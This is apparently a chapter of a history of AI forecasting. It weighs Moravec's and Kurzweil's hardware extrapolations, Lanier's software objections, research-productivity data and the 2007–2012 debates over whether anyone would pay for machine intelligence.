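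Moravec's reasoning about supercomputers doesn't fit with a prediction in the same article. He expected large computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, to learn from examples, and manufacturers to then copy the results into any number of cheap machines. In that case a company would compare the cost of the large computer with the wages of everyone the copies could replace, and might consider $20 million a low price.

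Moravec's account of AI's past also shows that cheaper computing did not guarantee AI researchers more of it. General computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but he estimated that the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. In the 1950s AI researchers used the largest computers available. In the 1960s their machines cost a few million dollars, in the early 1980s $100,000, and by 1990 a $1,000 personal computer gave them the same 1 MIPS. Funders had used the whole improvement to save money. Computer chess was an exception. Manufacturers lent it their best machines for the publicity, and chess programs went from atrocious to world champion. This supports the view that AI in the 1970s and 1980s was short of computing power, but it also means the shortage was partly a choice.

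### Kurzweil's equations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) tried to explain why the price of computing falls. He plotted how much computing speed $1,000 would buy on each of 49 machines, from the mechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to the personal computers of his own day. Engineers had used five technologies in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved quickly, and when one ran into limits, the next took over. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, described only the fifth. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

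He set out the mathematics most clearly in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, t is time, and each c is a constant. The simplest version has two equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first assumes that computing power per dollar rises in proportion to knowledge. Kurzweil considered this cautious, since separate innovations often multiply each other's effects. The second assumes that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to the power of their computers. Together they give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and the solution is exponential growth:

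W = W₀ exp(c₁c₂t)

These equations leave out human researchers. They also assume that a computer of a given power is equally useful for designing its successor no matter how much people already know, so new knowledge never becomes harder to find.

Kurzweil's data showed the growth rate itself rising, from a doubling every three years early in the century to one every year by its end. To account for that, he added N, the resources that people spend on computing:

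N = c₃ exp(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

The solution is now a double exponential, in which the rate of exponential growth also grows exponentially:

W = A exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) exp(c₄t)]

where A is a constant. (The formula in the 2001 essay simplifies to something slower, with t² in the exponent.) The percentage growth rate of knowledge at any moment is c₁c₂N, which is proportional to spending. If people spent half as much, knowledge would grow half as fast, and if they spent nothing, it would stop growing. The equations assume exponentially rising expenditure and derive accelerating progress from it. They make a conditional forecast, with the condition written in as N.

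Kurzweil expected the condition to hold because, he argued, people devote more resources to improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. This described the twentieth century well. But N, the spending term in his equations, depends only on the date, so the equations would predict the same spending even if customers stopped finding faster computers useful.

Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result, 20 million billion calculations a second, is 200 times Moravec's figure if one calculation counts as one instruction. He used a curve fitted to the twentieth-century data to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049. He also said that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient". He proposed developing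 the software by scanning the brain in detail and copying its methods.

### Vinge on why a ban would fail

A government could still forbid machine intelligence, whatever the trend in prices. Vinge (1993) had addressed this possibility in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium that March. He predicted intelligence greater than any human's, a higher standard than machine intelligence, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding these advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He expected progress to continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it. He called the outcome an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible.

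Dafoe's account of competition needs a first adopter, and the appeal to "every advance" helps to supply one. Somebody always owns the best logistics software or the best trading program, so competitive pressure can begin decades before an intelligent machine exists. But the argument works only while each advance is worth its cost, and in the previous decade some expensive ones had not been. The American and British governments matched Japan's Fifth Generation project but gained little by doing so.

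Vinge's argument also depends on hardware becoming as cheap as Moravec predicted. A ban on a dangerous program that runs on a $1,000 computer has to reach every household. If the program needs equipment that only a few companies can afford, inspectors have far fewer places to visit. Those companies still face the same competitive pressure, but a government can find them.

Vinge was less certain than his conclusion suggests, because he said only that the event would happen if it *could* happen. In August 1992 Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine, had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate at the time that computers were ten to 40 years from matching the brain's raw power. A minority suspected that single neurons do much more than people assumed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge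 wrote that if this minority was right, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers could no longer cope with the complexity of their designs, leaving the world with very powerful computers but no superhuman intelligence.

### "Someone is going to have to write the software"

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, accepted that hardware was improving exponentially, but in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000) he denied that this would produce intelligent machines. Before computers could design their own successors, someone would have to write the program that started the process, and he thought people had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. He accused the forecasters of confusing the ideal computers of theory with real ones, which run what programmers have managed to write.

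Real software, in Lanier's account, is brittle. A wrong character in a payroll program may stop the program or leave everyone unpaid, rather than make salaries slightly inaccurate. Software also suffers from lock-in, because programmers can't change an old program without repairing everything that depends on it. Lanier had hated the operating system UNIX in the 1970s and was dismayed to find the industry placing its hopes in a new version of it, Linux, in 2000.

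Lanier gave an example of software losing ground as hardware improved. Around 1990, his laptop took an hour to index his files for searching. Ten years later, he had a much faster laptop and more files, and indexing took all night. One cause is that the work can grow faster than the number of files. If a program compares every file with every other, a thousand times as many files require about a million times as many comparisons, so a computer a thousand times as fast takes a thousand times as long. Another cause is that components improve at different rates. The capacity of Lanier's disks had grown faster than the speed of the connections that read them. He added that hardware progress makes the problem worse because companies rush out new versions to take advantage of it, and programmers in a hurry don't plan for whoever has to modify their work.

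Lanier anticipated the reply that a program might learn, so that nobody would have to write it. On this view, someone could run a neural network on Linux and let the hardware improve until the network understood enough to rewrite its own operating system. He answered that, in every known case, the parts of a system that change fast can't change very much. Germs quickly evolve resistance to a drug, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. He also admitted that speech recognition and machine translation had improved, but he didn't ask whether the programs in those fields had anything in common.

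He concluded that "individual people who do specific things" would be responsible for whatever happened, and that treating technology as autonomous was "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy". If people believe that machines will become intelligent on their own, they excuse bad software in the present and stop asking who decided to build it.

### The replies from Kurzweil and Raymond

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) accused Lanier of "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulty of one's current task. Kurzweil could point to the biochemists who, in 1985, had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and wrongly doubted that anyone could finish it in 15 years. But the genome project went ahead because governments, chiefly the American one, committed billions of dollars to it. It is therefore as good an example of a project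 someone must choose to pay for as it is of exponential progress.

Lanier had asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether exponential trends came from an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil had a strong answer for computers. Nobody could name a calculating device from 1901 that offered better value than one from 2001, and adding more machines to his graphs made the trend clearer. This supports his data on computer prices more than his broader claim that all technological change accelerates, because someone has to decide which events count as major changes.

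Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, while the value of processors doubled every year. After 30 years at those rates, programmers would be 32 times as productive and hardware about a billion times as powerful. Kurzweil thus came close to conceding Lanier's point, at least for programs that people write by hand.

Kurzweil's best evidence came from speech recognition software. In 1985, $5,000 bought a program that recognized 1,000 words and required a pause between them. In 2001, $50 bought one that handled continuous speech and recognized 100,000 words. The price per word of vocabulary had fallen ten-thousandfold in 16 years, halving about every 15 months. The measure is crude, but this rate is much closer to the pace of hardware than to the six-year pace of programming.

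This is probably because such programs learned most of their content from recordings. Moravec had noticed the same pattern in programs that recognised printed letters. When computers ran at 10 MIPS, programmers designed the features these programs used, but once computers passed 100 MIPS, the better programs learned unusual typefaces from examples. Kurzweil, who had worked on pattern recognition himself, told Lanier that "self-organizing" methods such as neural networks could make a system more complex without making it more brittle. He took the genome as evidence that this was possible in principle. He estimated that, without its repetition, the genome contains 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. It can still give rise to a brain with 100 trillion connections, he said, because the brain organises itself as a person encounters the world.

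Kurzweil expected $1,000 hardware to match the brain by 2020 and the software to follow around 2030, after researchers had modelled the brain's several hundred regions. As evidence he cited the engineer Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing and used them to pick out one speaker against background noise. This was a real result but a small part of the task. Kurzweil also denied that "any particular story is inevitable", and claimed only that evolution, in which he included technology, would continue its exponential pace. He conceded little by this, because the exponential pace was what most readers disputed.

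The argument continued in January 2006 in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, where Lanier's *The Gory Antigora* contrasted software with DNA. A small change in an animal's genes usually has little or no effect, so evolution can improve the animal gradually, but a small change in a program too often causes a crash from which nobody learns anything. Lanier thought this brittleness would greatly slow any rapid takeoff, but acknowledged that a method of removing it would change his conclusion.

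The open-source programmer Eric Raymond disputed Lanier's argument in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*. He pointed out that a single mutation in the genes that lay out a fruit fly's body can be disastrous, and that people overlook most of the failures in human genes because the victims die in the womb. He considered lock-in a myth, because a company that has captured its whole market must keep raising prices until customers find it cheaper to leave. He blamed Microsoft Windows for most of the frustrations that Lanier attributed to software in general. He considered robust software an engineering problem, "albeit rather difficult", and argued that where programmers already knew how to build the flexible systems Lanier wanted, too few customers would pay for them.

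Raymond was right that biology hides its failures, but Lanier had a better case on how often they occur. Everyone carries dozens of new mutations, and most do no noticeable harm. Neither man said much about neural networks, the programs for which the comparison mattered most. A small change to one of the numbers that link a network's units usually changes the output only slightly, so a computer can improve the network through many small adjustments. Lanier's objection therefore applies much less to what a computer learns than to code that people write line by line.

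### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moravec, Kurzweil and Lanier all took the improvement of hardware more or less for granted. Economists later measured what it had required. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the early 1970s. They treat growth as a product:

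growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Doubling every two years is growth of about 35 percent a year, compounded continuously. If that rate stays the same while the number of researchers rises 18-fold, each researcher contributes an eighteenth as much as before. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which reported on an earlier version of the paper, research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8 percent a year. At that rate, productivity falls to an eighteenth of its starting level in a little over 40 years.

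The line on Moravec's and Kurzweil's graphs stayed straight because companies hired enough researchers to roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the industry had cut its research back to the level of the early 1970s at the end of the period, the same formula implies a doubling every 36 years instead of every two. The slowdown would have been smaller if research had stayed at that level all along, because researchers would have used up fewer of the easy ideas. Even so, Bloom and colleagues attribute the exponential growth to large increases in research effort, which physics did not require anyone to make.

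This contradicts an explicit assumption in Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). The paper assumes that an "essentially constant number of humans" adds to knowledge (W) at a steady rate and that each addition multiplies computer power (V), so that V = exp(W). The result is ordinary exponential growth, "a regular Moore's law". In reality, growth would have slowed if the number of people had stayed constant.

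He then supposed that computers take over the research, so that dW/dt = V, and found that computing power rises to infinity at a finite date. He called the link between knowledge and power "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and he tried weaker versions. With V = W, computing power grows only exponentially. Whether machines that do research would cause a runaway therefore depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Bloom and colleagues set out to measure.

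Moravec's history of chip-making fits their finding well. In the mid-1970s experienced engineers warned that chips with details of three micrometres were near their limit, because wires would interfere with each other, heat would build up, and stray impurities would spoil the components. Solutions already existed in laboratories, and Moravec says companies redirected "enormous resources" to make them work in production. He concluded that "where there is sufficient financial incentive, there is a way". He also described the pace of improvement as a standard that companies had to meet or lose business. Kurzweil quoted an IBM scientist, Randy Isaac, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", but preferred his own theory of evolution. Isaac's description explains the 18-fold increase better.

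A defender of inevitability could reply that customers wanted faster computers for their own reasons and their purchases paid for the next generation of chips, so no one had to decide to fund machine intelligence. This is largely right about the period. Moore's law took sustained effort, but it had millions of paying customers and several competing manufacturers, so it would have been very hard to stop. But a research effort that grows by 7 percent a year in an economy that grows by 3 percent doubles its share of the economy about every 18 years. It can do so for a long time if it starts small, but not indefinitely. And no one has to use cheaper chips for AI, as Moravec's three decades at 1 MIPS had already shown.

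### Which forecasts held

Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Grace (2015), of the forecasting research group AI Impacts, compared hardware prices at the time with his graph and found them "pretty consistent" with its extrapolation. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, can do about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second at ordinary precision, or about 52 trillion per $1,000. Moravec's estimate for a brain was 100 trillion instructions a second. One operation isn't quite one instruction, and the card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer, but the forecast was right to within a small factor and in the decade he named.

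Kurzweil's forecast missed by much more. He had predicted 20 million billion calculations a second for $1,000 around 2023, almost 400 times what the card offers. The card is several times faster in the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs can use, which is enough to pass Moravec's figure but still far short of Kurzweil's. The yearly doubling he saw in 2001 didn't last, let alone accelerate as his double exponential required. He came closer on supercomputers, which he expected to match his estimate of the brain's speed by 2010. IBM's Sequoia did so in 2012.

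Supercomputers passed Moravec's lower estimate in 2005, and no machine intelligence followed. Lanier would have predicted this, and it also fits Kurzweil's view that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient." It counts against reading the hardware curves as a timetable for intelligence. It does not refute Vinge, whose wide window runs until 2030.

Lanier was right that nobody would write an intelligent program by hand. Ordinary code also remained as brittle as he said: in July 2024, a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. But he was wrong to treat these problems as a barrier to AI in general, because the systems that succeeded after 2012 learned most of their abilities from data. Moravec and Kurzweil had both identified learning as the solution, although Kurzweil expected the design to come from detailed brain scans, and the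 engineers who built those systems used hardly any.

Moravec's worst guess was that no one would spend $20 million on computing to create one artificial mind while human minds were so cheap. Companies have since spent many times that sum to train a single model.

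## 2007 to 2012: the argument that nobody would pay, and the demand for proof

Around 2010, Moravec still seemed right that nobody would spend $20 million on computing to create one artificial mind. Most AI researchers worked on programs that each did a single task, such as recognising speech. Only a few small companies and nonprofits were trying to build machine intelligence itself, and some of the people involved complained that they couldn't raise money for it.

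One of the nonprofits, the Singularity Institute in California, studied how to make superhuman AI safe. Its supporters used "singularity" for the upheaval that Vinge and Kurzweil had predicted. Between 2009 and 2011 the institute's staff argued with Greg Fish, a software designer who wrote the blog Weird Things. Fish wanted anyone who predicted thinking machines to explain who would pay for them and how they would work.

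### The uphill argument in four steps

The case for calling machine intelligence an uphill project has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Existing programming and hardware can't produce machine intelligence.
2. Replacing them would take a great deal of money over many years.
3. Nobody has a good enough reason to provide that money.
4. So machine intelligence won't arise by default.

This reconstruction combines several posts in which Fish made one or two of the points at a time. He was often writing about Kurzweil's whole vision of the future, which included immortality and microscopic robots as well as AI.

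Fish supported the first premise much as Lanier had. In *why training a.i. isn't like training your pets* (Weird Things, 2011), he argued that a machine does only what people built it to do, and that it needs extra code even to accept a second task after finishing the first. He knew that neural networks learn from examples, but pointed out that people choose the problem and supply the correct answers.

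Fish put a price on the second premise in Weird Things' *your pricey ticket to immortality* (2009). He wrote that getting to where Kurzweil expected to be by 2045 would take more than half a century and "tens, if not hundreds of billions of dollars", because engineers would need radically new technologies and new materials to build them. He didn't say how much of the money was for AI.

Weird Things' *jaron lanier vs. history and the singularitarians* comes closest to stating the third premise. Fish thought Kurzweil's future would never happen because people respond to their immediate needs and don't plan "focused, sweeping construction and infrastructure projects". In Weird Things' *the last invention we would ever need…*, Fish adds a second motive for refusing, asking why people should devote their time to a machine intended to make them obsolete.

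Fish told readers of Weird Things (2009) that the singularity was a plausible idea worth pursuing, and he expected people to build some forms of AI. He objected to the assumption that they would build machine intelligence without deciding to.

The conclusion follows from the premises if "nobody" covers everyone who could afford the project, and if the third premise stays true for the whole period. A single rich enthusiast willing to pay would be enough to defeat the argument. The argument also needs a date, because a price that nobody will pay this decade may seem cheap to someone in 2060.

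### Whether ordinary research would cover the bill

Michael Vassar, the president of the Singularity Institute, attacked the third premise in a debate that Weird Things (2009) published. He accepted Fish's price and replied that the world would pay it anyway. Governments and companies were already spending many hundreds of billions of dollars a year on research. Vassar supposed that half of this would go to relevant fields, such as computer science and biotechnology, over the 36 years to 2045, and that a tenth of that half would pay for work that helped. He put the total at nearly a trillion dollars, which implies annual research spending of about $550 billion:

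$550 billion × 36 × 0.5 × 0.1 ≈ $990 billion

Fish answered that money for computer science in general doesn't buy progress towards one particular goal, because most researchers have other priorities. Laboratories would need decades of funding for that specific goal.

Their disagreement depends on the last factor, the share of work in those fields that helps. Vassar considered a tenth very conservative but hadn't measured it. If the share were only a thousandth, the total would be about $10 billion, at the bottom of Fish's range. The history of computing gives each man some support. People who bought ordinary computers had paid for the hardware Moravec predicted without caring about AI. But the typical AI program had stayed at 1 MIPS for three decades while that hardware improved, because nobody chose to spend the gains on AI.

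Some people who were trying to build AI agreed with Fish that it needed dedicated money. In December 2004 Justin Corwin, who was working on AI commercially, told a mailing list that "few people with no money" would not solve the problem. He wanted more funding than the field had ever had, but admitted that he didn't know how to defend AI research to an investor who mainly wanted a profit.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, disputed this in a reply on the same list, *Re: Conservative Estimation of the Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2004). He argued that people can't say how difficult a problem is unless they know exactly how to solve it, so Corwin, being baffled by AI, had no basis for estimating how many people it would take. The same objection applies to Fish's hundreds of billions, and to any confidence that Vassar's trillion would be enough. But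 it is too strict as a general rule, because governments regularly have to guess the cost of things nobody has done before, and the results of Strategic Computing were at least some evidence about the cost of AI.

Others denied that building AI had to be expensive. According to *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, a 2007 defence of such forecasts, cheaper computing would make it easier for even small groups to build AI. That would weaken the second premise and make the third almost irrelevant, since a small group would need little money and may have unusual motives. But this argument assumes that computing power was the expensive part, and in 2007 nobody knew what program to run.

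### What a digital person would be worth

Fish defended the third premise in early 2011 on LessWrong, an online forum close to the Singularity Institute. In comments collected there as *All of GregFish's Comments + Replies*, he asked why anyone would want a digital person when the world already had regular people. He argued that a company that wanted a computer to understand speech should build a speech recognition system, and that making a general intelligence for that purpose would be like building a 747 to fly one passenger across a state.

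A commenter, JoshuaZ, replied that a company could train one such machine and then copy it, which would be much more efficient than training many people separately. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train a person for a job and $10,000 to install a copy of a trained machine, so each copy saves $90,000. If the machine costs $100 billion to develop, which is within Fish's range, the savings would cover that after about 1.1 million copies, a small number compared with the world's roughly three billion workers.

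The odds of success change the answer more than the price does. If the project has a 1 percent chance of working, the developer needs to expect about 111 million copies to break even on average, and must also collect all the savings, which competitors would make difficult. So an investor in 2011 could reasonably refuse to pay for machine intelligence while agreeing that it would be enormously valuable. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the first. If engineers found a method that seemed to work, investors would lose most of their reason to refuse.

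Another commenter, TheOtherDave, questioned whether a company could buy good speech recognition on its own. Fish had typed "It's" where he evidently meant "Isn't", and a program would need a lot of knowledge about the world to detect the mistake. TheOtherDave thought tools that acquired such knowledge automatically would be worth building. This is a more serious problem for Fish than the copying argument, because he assumed that meeting people's immediate needs and building machine intelligence were different projects. If a really good language program needs broad knowledge of the world, customers who want only that program may pay for much of the rest of machine intelligence.

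The science fiction writer Charles Stross gave a different reason for doubting the demand. In "Three Arguments Against the Singularity", a blog essay of June 2011, he argued that human intelligence exists because it helped primates to survive, and that much of what comes with it is no use to someone who wants work from a machine. People would like computers that understand their language and can take a hint. They wouldn't want a self-driving car that argues about the destination or a robot housekeeper that watches television. Stross also expected trouble over the legal and moral status of conscious software, and he doubted that a developer would want an abandoned project to sue for maintenance. (His other two arguments were about copying human minds into computers and about whether people already live in a simulation.)

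Much of Stross's argument is persuasive, but it concerns artificial persons. A machine can do most intellectual work without getting bored or wanting a holiday, and the obliging machines he did expect would need considerable general ability. Developers who accept his argument have a reason to leave out independent goals, but little reason to limit competence.

*14 objections* had already questioned whether developers would also leave out the AI's independence. It gives the example of two competing corporations with AI advisers. In one, people read the advice and make each decision, while the other lets its AI act alone and so reacts much faster. The temptation to remove the people would be "immense". This applies Vinge's argument from competition to a design choice. The argument seems strongest in fields where speed decides who wins, such as trading or air combat, and weaker where customers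 can sue over a mistake.

### Allen's complexity brake

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, had started a brain research institute in 2003 with $100 million of his own money. In October 2011 he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in MIT Technology Review. They agreed with Kurzweil that faster hardware wouldn't be enough, and thought the software would require a deep scientific understanding of how people think.

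They argued that such understanding gets harder to extend as it grows. Each discovery about the brain tends to reveal more detail, which calls for more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake, and thought it would keep progress in brain science from accelerating as computing had. They didn't rule out a singularity, but expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near.

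Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. He again argued from the small size of the genome, concluding that the brain must reuse a limited number of patterns. He also pointed to Watson, the IBM system that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Watson had got most of its knowledge from documents, including encyclopaedias, rather than from programmers entering it by hand.

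The genome argument shows less than Kurzweil wanted. A short recipe can be very hard to work out from the finished product, and a person needs years of experience as well as genes. Watson was better evidence, because it suggested that engineers could give a machine useful knowledge without first understanding how people store theirs. *14 objections* had suggested, more radically, that a computer could simulate evolution and arrive at a mind that nobody understood. If either route works, the brake on neuroscience may not slow AI.

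Even where the brake applies, more money can offset it for a time, as it had in chip-making. The brake therefore supports the second premise, that machine intelligence would be expensive, but it doesn't show whether anyone would pay. Allen's founding of an AI research institute in 2014 is some evidence against the third premise.

### "Absent defeaters"

The philosopher David Chalmers set out an argument for the singularity in 2010 that is careful about its conditions. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as a human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

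1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" and "before too long" mean within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Only the first premise directly concerns whether machine intelligence will arrive, and Chalmers gave two main reasons for it. The first is that the brain is a machine, and if people learn to emulate it closely enough, the emulation will be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

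Chalmers listed three kinds of defeater: disasters, active prevention and disinclination, which is simply a lack of motivation.

Fish could have accepted all of Chalmers's argument. Its conclusion applies only if people have an adequate reason to build machine intelligence, and Fish said they might not. Of the three factors in "built by year T", Chalmers argued that feasibility is likely within centuries and set the other two, payment and not being stopped, to 1. He clearly labelled his forecast as conditional.

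The phrase "absent defeaters" makes a lack of motivation look like an unusual interruption, but for many projects it's normal. Someone could say that a town will have a second bridge within ten years, absent defeaters, and count "the council doesn't vote for it" as a defeater. That would be true, but it wouldn't help the townspeople judge whether to expect a bridge. Whether machine intelligence is like the bridge depends on what people already want. If companies are paying for steadily more capable programs and each one earns money, stopping short of machine intelligence needs an explanation, but it wasn't obvious in 2010 that this was happening.

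But Chalmers's long time span weakens the objection that people may not want to build AI. They would have to remain uninterested for centuries, even as hardware and scientific knowledge improved for other reasons. Chalmers himself thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist by 2100, though he would have been surprised to see it within 30 years. He considered software a bigger obstacle than hardware.

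### Goertzel's appeal and his colleagues' doubts

Ben Goertzel agreed that money was a serious obstacle and concluded that people should provide it. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) describes him as the chairman of the AI company Novamente and the founder of a series of conferences on AGI. He believed that he had a workable design for a thinking machine and lacked mainly the resources to build it. In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". Although he was among the most optimistic people in the field, the words in brackets make the outcome depend on effort, which is the opposite of claiming that it was inevitable.

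Goertzel then helped survey his colleagues to see whether they agreed. *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the answers of 21 people who attended the AGI conference in 2009. They estimated when AI would reach several milestones, including passing a Turing test, in which a machine has to hold a conversation well enough to be mistaken for a human. The median respondent gave a 10 percent chance of this by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

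The survey also asked for dates assuming the field received massive extra funding. The organisers meant this to be $100 billion, but a typing error changed it to $1 billion in some questions. The answers moved by only a few years. Baum and his co-authors concluded that the experts were sceptical about the effect of massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches.

This is a problem for Goertzel and for the second premise of the uphill argument. If a lack of money were the main thing holding the field back, a sum many times larger than its existing budget should bring the dates forward a lot. The respondents apparently thought the field was short of ideas, much as McCarthy had when he said it needed Einsteins before it needed a Manhattan Project.

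The survey's 21 respondents, all from one specialised conference, were a small and unrepresentative sample, and most AI researchers would probably have given later dates. The survey also compared existing funding with more funding, but didn't ask what would happen if the existing money stopped. Its results therefore can't show whether progress depended on that money, since a field that is unable to use an extra $100 billion can still collapse without the few million it has.

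### "Never, not in a million years"

The dispute over the burden of proof peaked in January 2011. Michael Anissimov of the Singularity Institute had written that intelligence is the most powerful known force in the universe, so a higher form of it would be a tremendous threat or opportunity for people. Fish criticised him in Weird Things' *waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011), complaining that nobody would give him a usable definition of superhuman intelligence and that predictions about it treated the technology as a black box.

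Someone objected in unsigned comments below the post. Fish addressed the writer as Michael, so he evidently thought it was Anissimov. The commenter asked whether AIs would never surpass humans in a general sense, "not in a million years". Fish asked what general sense he meant, since computers had always been better than people at calculation. Fish said a machine could do a lot of damage, but "a human has to build it".

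Anissimov complained that this wasn't an answer. He asked Fish to suppose that he and his friends did build a machine that could conquer everyone. Could it exist within a million years, yes or no? Fish asked about its original goal, its design and its "technology stack", meaning the hardware, programming languages and existing software it would be built from. He wouldn't agree to anything until he had the technical details and found them plausible.

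Each man was trying to make the other defend a much stronger claim than he had made. Fish had said that the predictions were vague and poorly supported. If he answered "never", he would have to prove that machine intelligence was impossible, which in 2009 he had said he did not believe. If he answered that it could exist, Anissimov could treat the matter as settled.

But admitting that something could happen within a million years concedes almost nothing. Suppose the chance that somebody funds and completes such a machine is just 1 percent per century, an invented figure. Somebody would almost certainly build it within a million years, because the chance that nobody does so in 10,000 centuries is 0.99^10,000, or less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Yet the chance that somebody builds it between 2011 and 2050 would be only about 0.4 percent. Anissimov's second version of the question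 is weaker still, because he asks Fish to suppose that someone has built the machine and then asks whether it could exist. That takes the funding for granted.

Fish's demand for a full specification was unfair in a different way. A full specification exists only when a project is nearly finished, so requiring one would rule out every forecast about a new technology. Vassar had made this point in the 2009 debate, when he said that if Kurzweil could spell out every invention his future required, "we would already be there". Fish had a better case when he asked for definitions, because without them nobody can tell whether a prediction has come true. The phrase "surpass humans in a general sense" did need one.

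### Grounds for each claim

A fairer rule is that people should support the claims they actually make. A forecaster who calls machine intelligence inevitable by some year has to show that it is feasible and that, whatever people realistically choose to do, somebody will pay for it and nobody will stop it. She needs evidence about costs and motives, but not a blueprint. Someone who calls it impossible has to give a principle that rules it out, because the lack of a design in 2011 doesn't show that no design could work.

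The claim that nobody will pay also needs support, although it can sound like mere caution. It is a prediction about what every government, company and rich person who could afford the project will decide, for as long as the forecast runs. A critic can avoid this burden by saying only that the other side hasn't proved its case, as Fish often did, but that doesn't justify concluding that machine intelligence won't arrive.

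Several writers followed something like this rule. Stross began by admitting that he couldn't prove there would be no singularity, because he would have to show that a complex activity nobody had really attempted was impossible. He offered guesses about likelihood instead. The futurism bloggers at The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, disagreed about whether a singularity would happen but agreed that it wasn't inevitable. They quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience".

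*Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a forum post critical of the Singularity Institute, listed the premises that would all have to hold for an AI to improve itself explosively. One was that the process must be economically feasible as well as physically possible. The post's example was antimatter. Half a gram would match the Hiroshima bomb, but producing that much would take two billion years. The example shows that something physically possible can be out of reach in practice, but not whether this is true of AI. The post also multiplied the probabilities of its premises, and Yudkowsky had warned in 2004 that people who do this often count the same doubt again at every step.

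His example was a coin that may be weighted to land heads 90 percent of the time. If it is weighted, the chance of three heads in a row is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. If someone thinks the coin is equally likely to be weighted or fair, the chance is 0.5 × 0.729 + 0.5 × 0.125, or about 43 percent. Someone who counts the doubt about the weighting again at each flip gets a much lower answer. People can make the same error with the uphill argument. An investor may refuse to pay because she doubts that the machine is feasible, so a forecaster who has already allowed for that doubt shouldn't subtract it again when estimating whether anyone will pay.

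By these standards, most published predictions did badly. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, drew on a collection of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates varied widely and showed no sign of converging, and experts' dates were much like everyone else's. More than a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which is soon enough to be exciting but so far off that few people would hold the predictor to it.

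Armstrong and colleagues also found that credentials were a poor guide to the accuracy of predictions. They judged that the Dartmouth proposal of 1955, written by leading specialists, would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, yet it was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom many AI researchers resented, was much closer to the truth about the field's difficulties. Kurzweil's 1999 predictions did surprisingly well when volunteers checked them, but his own assessment of them was very inaccurate.

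The paper separates dated predictions from plans, which are claims only that a method would work if somebody decided to carry it out. Its example of a plan is building AI by scanning a brain and simulating the scan. Many arguments of the period were plans that people read as dated predictions. Chalmers's argument from brain emulation and Goertzel's ten-year target were both close to plans.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for hidden assumptions in a trend by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would still have held. The economist Robin Hanson had used the dates of earlier revolutions, such as farming and industry, to predict when the next would come. But the industrial revolution might have started much later if Europe had had less coal, so the pattern depends on accidents. They think Moore's law passes this test better, because it is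 hard to think of a small change that would have broken it without also ending modern civilisation, though they concede that it may need a free market.

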